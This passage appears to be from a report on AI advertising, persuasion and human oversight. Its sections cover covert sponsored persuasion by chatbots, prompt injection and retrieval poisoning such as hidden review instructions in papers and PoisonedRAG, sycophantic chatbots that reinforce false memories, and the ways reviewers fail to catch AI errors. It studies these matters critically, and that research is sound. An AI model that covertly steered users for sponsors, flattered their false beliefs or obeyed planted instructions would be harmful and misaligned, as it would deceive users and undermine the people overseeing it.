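*Test af annoncer i ChatGPT* (2026) sets out OpenAI's rules for its first test of advertisements. Adults who use the free version or the cheaper Go subscription see the advertisements. OpenAI labels them as sponsored, visually separates them from the answer, and keeps them away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It chooses them based on the topic of the conversation, the person's past chats and how they reacted to earlier advertisements. Users can turn this personalisation off, and advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks. OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

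OpenAI has since tried new advertising formats. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, reports a test of advertisements that appear while a user waits for an answer. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, AI agents sponsored by a business that users can chat with after clicking on its advertisement. 최 (2026), in the Korean news report *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, adds that OpenAI marks these chats as advertising and keeps them apart from ChatGPT's own answers. Advertisers will also be able to have an advertisement's wording adapted to the conversation.

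Users can't easily verify OpenAI's promise that answers stay independent. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that without access to the training, they cannot audit whether an answer has been subtly changed to favour a product. It also argues that advertisers are unlikely to settle for a labelled box when they could be part of the answer. This concern about incentives is not evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise. Outsiders can still test the answers, for example by asking the same questions before and after a company starts to advertise. But answers that depend on a user's past chats may differ from what testers see.

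OpenAI reported in March that the advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it did not publish those measures. Trust is also a poor test of influence, because people can keep trusting an assistant that is steering them.

### Sponsored recommendations inside the answer

A labelled advertisement below an answer is very different from an answer that promotes the product. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared several degrees of promotion in two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Participants chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2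 and Claude Opus 4.5, which did about equally well.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first in an ordinary search, without a label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Shown first by a chatbot, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
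| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the percentage of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

Placing the sponsored books first had little effect, even in a chat. Most of the influence came from what the chatbot wrote. It praised the sponsored books in descriptions that were 67 words longer on average, and it gave the other books short, flat descriptions or added caveats. It rarely made false claims. As in the example of the prosecutor and the judge, most of the influence can come from the choice of true statements. The caveats and flat descriptions were more closely associated with successful steering than the praise was, although the experiment did not vary them separately.

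The labels seem to have helped little, but the experiment cannot show that they are useless. The difference between 61.2% and 55.5% is compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12 percentage points to a very small increase. The two conditions also came from separate experiments, and the labelled one ran about two weeks later. One experiment should not settle the matter, because the effects of disclosure on advertising in AI answers have had comparatively little systematic evaluation (*LLMAdBench*, 2026).

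The detection score of 35.1% is also hard to interpret. Participants in that group had seen the sponsorship labels, and the researchers asked whether they had noticed any bias. Some may not have counted openly labelled promotion as bias. The low scores in the groups without labels are stronger evidence that people missed the steering. Only 22% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 15% did when the chatbot hid its aim. Most people who did report bias could name the right books.

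Hiding the aim reduced the influence, because the chatbot described the other books more fairly. An operator who fears exposure may therefore have to accept less influence. But the hidden version still led about 14 percentage points more people to a sponsored book than neutral descriptions did in the same kind of chat.

The harm to participants is less clear. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. After choosing, participants could give up their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence of "genuine conviction", but most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book priced at $7.40 on average. The experiment measured choices people did not care much about, and a firm preference would be harder to shift. About 5 percentage points fewer people in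 the three persuasion groups kept their book when they learned which books had been sponsored.

*Just Ask for a Table* tested 23 leading models and found that most, after a gentle nudge from the operator's side, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The test did not measure whether travellers would buy the ticket. Together with the book experiment, it suggests that many models would recommend what a sponsor wants and that many people would follow the models' recommendations. The paper also found that a short request from the user was enough to overcome the sponsored recommendation in twelve models.

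OpenAI's labelled boxes most resemble the second row of the table, where promotion had little effect. Sponsored Agents are closer to the fourth row, since the agent can argue for a product in a chat that OpenAI marks as advertising. One helpful difference is that the user has clicked on a company's advertisement and knows whose agent it is. In the book experiment, the chatbot that argued for the sponsor was also the shopper's only adviser.

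### Content planted by outsiders

An AI assistant can pass on a third party's slant even if its operator is honest. Assistants that search the web write their answers from the pages they find, so anyone who can publish a page can try to become a source. Marketing firms call the legitimate version of this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older practice of designing pages to rank well in search results. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term, reported in 2024 that rewriting a page could make it up to 40% more visible in AI answers.

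A false page can also have this effect. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described an article he had put on his own website, ranking himself first among technology reporters who eat hot dogs competitively. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim. This was an easy case because there were no other pages on the subject to contradict his. Answers about a new supplement or an obscure local candidate could be manipulated in the same way. Velez and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from July 2026 on politicians who try to change what chatbots say about them. They think biased sources could have larger effects than their own hidden instruction did.

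States may be trying the same thing on a larger scale. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages and attract few human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about 33% of their answers, and suggested that the network's real audience was AI systems.

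Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed this in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year. They questioned four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site, often to debunk it. In their view, the chatbots cited these sites mainly when reliable sources had published little on the subject.

The choice of questions explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked about false claims that the network was already spreading, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for help promoting it. Its 33% shows how the chatbots performed on these adversarial prompts, while the lower figures are probably closer to what an ordinary reader would see. The two studies' findings are also more compatible than they appear, because if chatbots pick up propaganda where reliable sources are missing, a propagandist can look for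 such gaps or invent a story that nobody else has covered.

Outsiders can also plant text addressed to the AI system instead of the human reader. A language model receives its instructions and the source data as one stream of text, and it cannot always tell them apart. A sentence hidden in a document may therefore change how the model summarises it. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers containing concealed instructions for AI systems to review them favourably. A scientist who judged one of these papers from an AI summary could have unknowingly passed on the author's own verdict.

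Some companies have tried to influence later conversations as well. Microsoft's security researchers reported in February 2026 that 31 companies had put hidden instructions behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. The companies used these instructions to try to make the visitor's assistant remember them as trusted sources. Microsoft counted attempts, so its figure does not show how often they worked or whether any user changed a decision.

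The highest success rates come from laboratories. In an attack called PoisonedRAG, Wei Zou and colleagues added five false texts to a collection of millions and got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. They had tailored the texts to particular questions, whereas an outsider on the open web must guess what people will ask and compete with every other page. The result is best read as a measure of what happens once planted text reaches the model, and how often it does so in ordinary use is disputed.

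This risk depends considerably on the source data. A single planted review should not get into Amazon's digest, because the rule that excluded the photographer's report of a jammed shutter would exclude it too. An assistant that answers from whatever it finds on the web has no comparable barrier.

### Adjusting the influence to the person

A conversational system can change its approach when someone hesitates, whereas a newspaper advertisement is the same for every reader. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, considers this the main danger and compares the system to a thermostat, which keeps measuring the temperature and adjusting the heating until the room reaches the target. In Rosenberg's version, a sponsor sets the target, such as getting someone to buy a particular car. The system then tries to influence the person, detects the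 reaction, adjusts its tactics and tries again.

Rosenberg is mainly concerned with AI glasses, which could observe where people look and how their faces respond. In one imagined example, the glasses show a man two computer-generated customers at the next table in a coffee house, talking about how much they like their new car. When he seems interested in the engine, they say more about its performance. A text chat provides fewer signals, but people still reveal a lot when they ask a question, raise an objection or change the subject.

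Rosenberg also argues that such an exchange would be unequal. The system may have data on a person's interests and on which arguments worked last time, while the person has nothing comparable on the system. It can also select from a huge supply of facts faster than anyone could check them. Every intermediary that summarises data has this last advantage, whether or not it is built into glasses.

The argument is plausible, but no experiment supports it, and the comparison with a thermostat makes the task look too easy. A heater reliably warms a room, but a system that notices a person's doubt may misread it or have no argument that would remove it. The person can also end the conversation.

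The evidence on personalisation is mixed. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues found that chatbots tailored their descriptions of sponsored books to the reader much more often than those of other books. The stronger this tendency was, the more often people chose sponsored books. But the researchers did not control when the chatbots tailored their descriptions, and tailoring may have been most common with people who had revealed a lot about their tastes and were easier to persuade anyway. Sabour and colleagues gave all three of their assistants the participants' scores on a personality test, so their experiment cannot show whether the scores made any difference.

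Two 2025 experiments on political persuasion isolated the effect of personal data. In online debates run by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it knew basic facts about the other person, such as age and political affiliation. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. In a much larger study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, personalisation added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to supply more information, made a much bigger difference. The larger study deserves more weight, so the gain from personal data in political arguments is probably small.

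The field experiment by Velez and colleagues also counts somewhat against the idea that familiarity makes people easy to steer. Many participants had given the assistant a description of their preferences from their previous AI product, and they used the assistant for about three months. Covert arguments still had very little effect. But the assistant did not try out tactics and keep those that worked, so the experiment did not test Rosenberg's loop.

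Shopping may favour personalisation more than politics does, because an argument that fits a person's needs is often a good reason to buy. A reader who likes sea stories benefits from hearing that a book is set on a ship. Personalisation becomes harmful when the system uses information about the shopper to choose which faults to leave out. For example, an assistant told about a shopper's planned trip to photograph birds could describe a camera's zoom at length and never mention its faulty shutter.

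Ordinary advertising systems already contain a slower version of the loop. OpenAI selects advertisements partly by how a person reacted to earlier ones, and it uses the advertisements' performance to improve later selections. OpenAI says this process affects only the advertisements. A company that applied the same process to the answers could test many wordings on many people and keep those that sold the most, without needing to read anyone's face.

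## Does a human in the loop catch the errors?

A human in the loop can catch an AI system's errors only under certain conditions. Suppose a police officer must approve a report that an AI system drafted from a body-camera recording. To catch a mistake, the officer needs evidence independent of the draft, such as the recording or a clear memory of the incident. The officer also needs time to compare the two, the skill to recognise a mistake, some reason to doubt the draft, and the power to change it.

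Several experiments suggest that reading an AI's account of an event can alter what people remember, so even the memory of an officer who was at the scene may not be independent evidence.

### When the summary changes the reviewer's memory

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) first tested how well AI models describe a simple event. They used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. The junction has a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign (the American "give way") in the other. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each wrote five summaries of each clip. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers asked the models for at least 300 words of neutral, factual description without speculation.

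Of the 20 summaries, 19 left out the collision. Each contained 7 to 21 mistakes, and on average they omitted 51.6% of the event's central details. Twelve added something not in the video, such as extra pedestrians or vehicles. One stated that the pedestrian did not enter the road.

These are poor results for such a simple task, but two clips, two models and one prompt are too few to estimate a general error rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is also a small, cheap model from 2025. The police software that SmarterArticles describes drafts reports from body-camera audio, so mistakes in describing video may not carry over to it.

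The researchers then tested whether a mistake in a summary affects people who saw the event themselves. They recruited American adults online and analysed the answers of 328. Each person watched one of the clips and came back 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it, which named either the right road sign or the wrong one. Everyone then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video.

People who had read an accurate summary identified the sign correctly 83.6% of the time. Those who had read a misleading one did so only 44.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, though they still remembered other parts of the video. The Russian medical news report *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (Хусаинов, 2026) gives an average score of 91.4% on the other 11 questions.

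The gap of 39 percentage points somewhat overstates the harm done by the misleading summary, because accurate summaries also helped people who had forgotten the sign. Suppose some readers answered whatever the summary said and the rest relied on their own memory. The gap then equals the share who followed the summary, about 39%, and the other 61% must have been right about 73% of the time. If the followers would otherwise have guessed, about 64% of all participants would have been right without any summary. If they would have remembered as well as the others, the figure would have been 73%. On these assumptions, one wrong word in the summary lowered accuracy by 19 to 28 points, which is still a large effect.

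It is also unclear whether the summary replaced people's memory of the sign or filled a gap, since some may never have noticed it. The difference matters to psychologists, but a reviewer who approves a summary with the wrong sign does the same harm in both cases.

The experiment did not test the most common serious mistake from the first part. Instead, the researchers took one of the better summaries and changed the road sign in it. Someone who saw a car hit a pedestrian would probably notice if a summary left out the collision. A wrong road sign is easier to miss, and it could matter just as much to a court deciding who was at fault.

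Timing may matter too. SmarterArticles describes 1978 experiments by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues, which also used stop and yield signs. Misleading information did more damage when people saw it just before the memory test than right after the event. Sim and colleagues also presented it just before the test, so an officer who reads a draft an hour after the incident might resist its mistakes better than their participants did.

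Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with a police report in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*. They had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and return a day later for the part of the study involving an AI-generated report. Errors in the AI-generated report distorted people's memory of the incident and their view of it. Actively reviewing the report gave partial protection, according to the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026).

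### Chatbots that confirm a false memory

A conversation may distort memory more than a document does. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery. A control group went straight to a memory test. Everyone else first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One of those five asked about a security camera where the robbers dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot.

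Some people answered these questions on a form, and others answered a chatbot that followed a fixed script. A third group answered a language-model chatbot that the researchers had told to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When someone said yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot confirmed the answer and added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' car and perhaps their faces.

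The table shows how many of the five false details people remembered as true, on average.

| Interview | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not clearly cause more false memories than the form, so agreement and elaboration probably made the last chatbot worse. Chan and colleagues stress that the false memories it caused had not faded after a week. But the control group's errors nearly doubled in that time, which cut the gap between the two groups from about 26 points to 16.

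Language models tend to agree with their users even without being instructed to. A reviewer who asks an assistant whether its own draft is right may therefore only have their existing view confirmed, like a witness whose interviewer agrees with whatever they say.

Researchers at the same laboratory later compared conversations with summaries. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes an experiment in which each participant read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. A control group did nothing further. The others either read an AI summary of the article or discussed it with GPT-4o, and in half of these groups the AI mixed false statements with true ones.

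MIT Media Lab reports that misleading chats produced significantly more false recollections than misleading text. *Slip Through the Chat*, an account on a personal website, reports that the misleading chat group had 2.92 times the control group's rate of false recollections. Each group had only 36 people, so the exact ratio is uncertain. People whom the AI misled also remembered less of the true information and were less confident about what they did remember, according to Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie it can make you believe it*.

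People's confidence in their memory may be a poor guide to when they should check an AI's output. Shen and LC (2026) had people watch a short robbery video and write a witness statement with an AI assistant. Studio for Narrative Spaces' *GenAI Shapes Eyewitness Recall* reports that, with an ordinary version of the assistant, people who believed they understood the event more clearly were more likely to trust its output. Perhaps they trusted it because it agreed with them. But a reviewer who reads less carefully because they feel sure is less likely to notice a wrong detail.

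### How many of an AI's mistakes do doctors catch?

Professionals with years of training should be better reviewers than people who watched a clip. The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), which gave 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, judged whether the sources it cited supported that answer, and could change their own.

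CORA searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers. In this test it ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model that anyone can download. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with its help. Chanda and colleagues also report how often physicians changed their minds when CORA was right and when it was wrong, and these counts imply the following results:

| Correct answers | When CORA was right (644 decisions) | When CORA was wrong (92 decisions) | All 736 decisions |
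|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 73% | 52% | 70.8% |
| Physicians with CORA | 90% | 34% | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 100% | 0% | 87.5% |

The physicians caught about a third of CORA's errors, ending with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where it was wrong. In 44 of the other 61 cases, their own first answer was also wrong. In the remaining 17, they started with the right answer but changed it.

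Physicians working without CORA did worse on the questions it got wrong than on those it got right. Questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for physicians too, so a reviewer's usual accuracy overstates how many of an AI's errors the reviewer can catch.

The physicians also rejected a lot of good advice. In 61 of the 171 cases where their first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, they still ended with a wrong answer. This is under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias, and the physicians lost far more correct answers to it in this experiment. In another 6 cases, they started with the right answer and abandoned it although CORA agreed with them. Overall, their review corrected 31 of CORA's errors and introduced 67 new ones.

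CORA would therefore have scored higher without the physicians. But a reviewer who accepted CORA's answer whenever it was right, and kept their own when only theirs was right, would have scored 94%. Although the physicians knew enough to improve on CORA considerably, they had trouble telling when to trust it.

The comparison probably favors the AI. The questions came from public collections that Llama 4 may have seen in training. On recent case reports, which it could not have seen, Llama 4 with CORA's search answered 62% of questions correctly. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the case-report questions had no answer options. Still, physicians would probably contribute more where the AI is weaker. A physician in a clinic can also examine the patient and gather evidence that isn't in an exam question.

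### Why a source or an explanation can make review worse

Many developers try to help reviewers by having the AI explain its answer or cite its sources. An explanation helps a reviewer tell good advice from bad only if wrong answers come with visibly worse explanations. But a language model can often argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one, so a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to judge the answer may judge the argument instead and accept right and wrong answers alike.

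Citations were informative in the test by Chanda and colleagues. When most of the physicians who rated a question agreed that a source supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found no support. When physicians were initially wrong and CORA was right, they took its advice in 76.9% of cases where they saw a supporting source and in 34% of cases where they did not.

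The same apparent support from a source misled physicians when CORA was wrong. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. These numbers are small. The researchers also did not randomly assign which cases had apparent support, so a physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it in the source.

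A real, accurate source can still support a wrong answer. For example, a guideline may correctly recommend a cream for a skin disease, but the patient in the question may have a form of the disease that needs a different treatment. To notice the error, the physician has to know what the guideline leaves out, because checking the quotation will only confirm that it is accurate.

It would be too harsh to call the physicians careless. In 144 cases, they saw a supporting source and either they or CORA, but not both, had the right answer. CORA was right in 121 of these, so someone who always followed it in those cases would have done well on average but still adopted 23 wrong answers. Even without apparent support, CORA was right in 50 of the 75 cases where only one side had the right answer, and this is where the physicians rejected most of the good advice they received. Without knowing CORA's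 record, they could hardly have judged how far to discount its unsupported answers.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate on written cases, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the AI's diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

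### A general warning is a weak reason to doubt

People need a reason to look closely at one answer and not another. A missing source gave the physicians that reason, and they resisted nearly all of the wrong answers that had no supporting source. Telling people that AI wrote something seems to do much less. In the road-sign experiment, 46.3% of misled readers answered correctly when they believed the summary came from an AI, compared with 43.4% when they believed a professional transcriber had written it, a difference that could easily be chance. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) also reports that trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference.

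*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) reports a similar result for health advice. Participants read AI-written dialogues, some accurate and some pseudoscientific. About 62% recognised that an AI was involved, but they found the dialogues as credible as the other participants did.

This is not surprising, because the label "AI wrote this" applies equally to every sentence, including the many correct ones, so readers can't use it to find the errors. An officer checking a 2,000-word report would be better off knowing that the system had trouble transcribing one particular exchange.

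### Are people and AI better together?

The most common summary of this research is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled more than a hundred studies. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports its finding that combinations of people and AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations lost performance on tasks that required a decision and gained on tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better.

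CORA did help the physicians in the dermatology test. They improved by 12 percentage points with it, but still fell 5 points short of CORA alone. The improvement is the relevant figure for a hospital considering an AI tool for its doctors. A hospital that already lets an AI make the decisions, and promises that a doctor will review them, needs the comparison with the AI alone to know whether the review improves those decisions.

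Most medical trials are better evidence on the first question, and their results vary. *AI Consilium* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than those with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. Either the physicians ignored good answers or they failed to get them from the model. In a 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or second opinion. Neither of the later trials showed that physicians with AI reliably beat AI alone.

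A pooled analysis that *AI Consilium* cites found that language models improve clinicians' average performance on several kinds of diagnosis. But the effects varied a lot between studies, and trials with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

The meta-analysis suggests that reviewers have a harder time adding anything as the AI improves. Wilson and colleagues infer from it that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, but that does not follow. If people get 75% of decisions right, an AI gets 70%, and the two together get 80%, the combination is 5 points better than people alone. If the AI then improves to 90% and the combination to 85%, the combination is 5 points worse than the AI alone, but it makes fewer mistakes than before.

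There are also reasons to have a reviewer besides improving average accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. A doctor who stops one fatal dose may do more good than several needless corrections do harm. These averages don't show whether people are especially good at catching the worst errors.

### Time, and the approval of agents' work

Review takes time, and people often introduce AI to save time. In the 2025 trial, physicians who used GPT-4 made better decisions but took longer than those without it. An employer who expected the same staff to handle more patients would remove the extra time that may have led to the better decisions.

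Older research on automation supports this concern. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies in aviation, medicine and the military. They found that people skip independent checks most when they have a lot on their minds, and attributed this to how people divide their attention. If they are right, automation bias is mainly a problem of attention rather than laziness, and telling a busy reviewer to be careful would do little. Slowing reviewers down or drawing their attention to the right place depends on how the system is designed.

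The problem is probably worse for someone who supervises a software agent. The agent may interrupt the person's other work many times to ask for permission while it changes a program. A supervisor who does not read the changed code has only the agent's account of it, so the first condition for effective review is missing.

There is much less good evidence here than in medicine. A supervisor's approval rate can be a misleading measure of how well they catch errors. Suppose an agent makes 500 requests in a week and 5 of them are harmful. A supervisor who approves everything has an approval rate of 100%, and one who refuses only the 5 harmful requests has a rate of 99%. A high approval rate could therefore mean that the supervisor is inattentive or that the agent is usually right. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know which requests were harmful, for instance by adding some harmful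 ones on purpose.

### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing" when someone makes an AI system sound safe by saying there is a human in the loop, without saying what the human does. They model the term on greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are.

They trace part of the confusion to the word "loop". In engineering, a control loop runs from sensors to a controller and back to the machine, so a person in that loop can change what the machine does. In ordinary speech, keeping a colleague in the loop only means keeping them informed, usually on the understanding that they won't need to act. An organisation can promise the first kind of involvement but only keep someone informed, for example by sending a manager a weekly list of automated refusals.

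The reviewer's power to overrule the AI matters here. The physicians in the dermatology test could always overrule CORA, as participants in such experiments usually can, so the experiments provide little evidence about reviewers who can't. An official has the same formal role but a much weaker position if they need a supervisor's permission to depart from the AI's recommendation, or if they have to justify disagreeing with it but not agreeing.

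Wilson and colleagues also draw on Ben Green, who argues that requirements for human oversight can make flawed government algorithms look legitimate and let agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. The person who signed off on the decision takes the blame, even if they had no realistic chance of spotting the mistake. Some legal protections apply only to fully automated decisions, which gives organisations another reason to add a nominal reviewer.

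The criticism is convincing, but *Humanwashing* is an argument about language and does not measure how often people are reviewers in name only. Wilson and colleagues call for surveys of how often people override AI systems or go along with them. They accept that people and machines can complement each other, and object mainly to assuming that this happens automatically. They suggest asking what effect the human has on the decision and what evidence there is for that effect.

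In some settings, there is evidence that people catch the AI's errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue both with and without an AI model built for that purpose. The AI improved diagnoses more often than it made them worse. Accuracy fell with the AI in 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). The AI gave a wrong prediction 120 times, but only 12 of the 32 declines were classified as pathologists adopting its mistake.

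The pathologists had most of what a reviewer needs. They were experts, they made the diagnosis themselves, and they had the tissue image as evidence independent of the AI. Someone checking a summary against a memory of yesterday's events is in a very different position. But the AI was wrong in only about 2% of cases, so the trial cannot show how well the same pathologists would do with a less accurate model, or how carefully they would look after several years with one that was almost always right.

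## When does this influence take away a person's autonomy?

A slanted summary can get past both the reader and a human reviewer, but that does not necessarily mean anyone has lost their autonomy. People often buy cameras because a friend was enthusiastic, and few would say this takes away their autonomy. Philosophers disagree about what separates ordinary influence from manipulation, especially when an AI system produces a slant that nobody asked for.

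Suppose a shop tunes its review digests to raise sales. Several buyers of a camera have reported a jammed shutter, so the complaint is common enough to include. Every sentence in the digest is true, but it praises the zoom and picture quality and leaves out the shutter. A manager may have told the system to omit complaints about expensive cameras. Or the shop's software may have tried twenty versions on different shoppers and kept the one that sold the most cameras, without anyone reading it. A similar slant could arise without any tuning if the model's training makes it lean towards praise, as Quan and Shen suspect of TripAdvisor's digests.

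### Four accounts of manipulation

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Manipulation usually works by exploiting a weakness, such as people's tendency to anchor on whatever they read first, and does not require a lie. They focus on awareness because people who know that someone is trying to sway them can take that into account.

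An influence can count as open even if people do not know every detail of it. In the article's example, smokers can guess roughly why a cigarette packet carries a graphic warning. If they learned that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to put it there so that people would switch from smoking to drinking, they would rightly feel manipulated, even though the picture was the same. Shoppers similarly assume that a digest reports what the reviewers thought. If the manager chose its contents to sell cameras, that assumption is wrong and the influence is hidden.

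Susser and colleagues also hold that an attempt counts as manipulation only if it succeeds. By that standard, a shopper who ignored the digest was not manipulated, and neither were people in the eight-week field experiment whose decisions the covert arguments did not affect. The article therefore focuses on "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation.

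The philosopher Robert Noggle starts from the mental states that the manipulator tries to produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of these ideals. The manager does this by drawing attention to the zoom and giving shoppers the false impression that the shutter is reliable. But Noggle goes by the manipulator's own view of the ideal, so a manager who sincerely thought the jams were the buyers' fault would mislead shoppers without manipulating them.

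Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, looks instead at why someone chose a particular means of influence. On this view, influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and the means was not chosen in order to show people good reasons. The manager mentioned the zoom because it sells, and would have mentioned something else if that had sold better, so the influence is manipulative even if the zoom is an excellent reason to buy the camera.

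Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden. House buyers may know why an estate agent has made the kitchen smell of fresh cookies, and customers notice when a company makes a subscription exhausting to cancel. Susser and colleagues reply that people who see the influence still make their own decision, even if for bad reasons.

The disagreement matters for disclosure. If the shop printed "we write these summaries to increase sales" above each digest, Susser and colleagues would no longer call the digest manipulative, but Klenk still could. In the book experiment described earlier, more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book even when the chatbot's recommendations came with a warning and labels. Klenk also worries that defining manipulation as hidden influence makes potential victims responsible for uncovering it, when the people doing the influencing should change their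 behaviour.

Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, defines AI manipulation as subtle, covert influence that an AI system has on people's thoughts, beliefs or decisions without their full awareness, whether or not anyone intended it. The change must come mainly from using the system, but it may build up over many conversations and can affect large numbers of people at once. Cheong leaves intention out of the definition because data suppliers, developers and the companies that deploy a model all shape its answers, so a slant may not come from any one of them.

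### When nobody intended the slant

All four accounts condemn the manager, but they give different verdicts on the other two cases:

| Account | A manager ordered the slant | Sales tests selected it | It is a by-product of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Manipulation | Only if the shop meant to hide how it chose the wording | Not manipulation |
| Noggle (1996) | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
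| Klenk | Manipulation | Manipulation | Probably not |
| Cheong | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |

Susser and colleagues require the hiding to be deliberate, because people expect accidents and unconscious causes in their lives but do not expect secret meddling. The sales tests are a borderline case because nobody decided to leave out the shutter, but somebody decided to choose the wording based on sales and may also have decided not to tell shoppers. On Noggle's account, the shop did not manipulate shoppers, since nobody was trying to give them a false impression.

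Klenk developed the indifference account partly to cover cases like this. His example is web software that tests several page designs and automatically installs the winner, which may contain tricks that no employee chose or noticed. The influence still has the goal of increasing sales, and the software selects the design without regard to whether it helps customers see their reasons. A by-product of training has no such goal, and Klenk's account excludes purely accidental influence.

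Cheong's definition covers all three cases but may cover too much. Even an honest digest of several hundred reviews influences people in ways they are not fully aware of, because they cannot know what it left out. Klenk admits to a similar risk. A language model's basic task is to continue a text, not to reveal reasons, so everything it writes could count as manipulative. A definition that broad would not help anyone tell a fair summary from a dishonest one.

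Klenk suggests asking what the system would have produced if its purpose had been to show this person the relevant reasons, and comparing that with what it did produce. In the camera example, an auditor could have the same model write a digest meant only to help shoppers decide. If the shutter appeared in that digest but not in the shop's, the auditor would have evidence of indifference without reading the manager's emails. The auditor would still have to judge what a helpful digest contains, and Klenk accepts that the account needs more work on this.

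The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions the option of tracing the problem back to a designer who did not take enough care. This seems the most useful approach to the sales tests. Someone chose to reward sales and not to read the winning text, and could have foreseen the result, so we can hold that person responsible without assuming they intended to manipulate anyone. The approach can also cover the by-product of training once an operator has learned that its digests are too rosy, because keeping them that way is then a decision.

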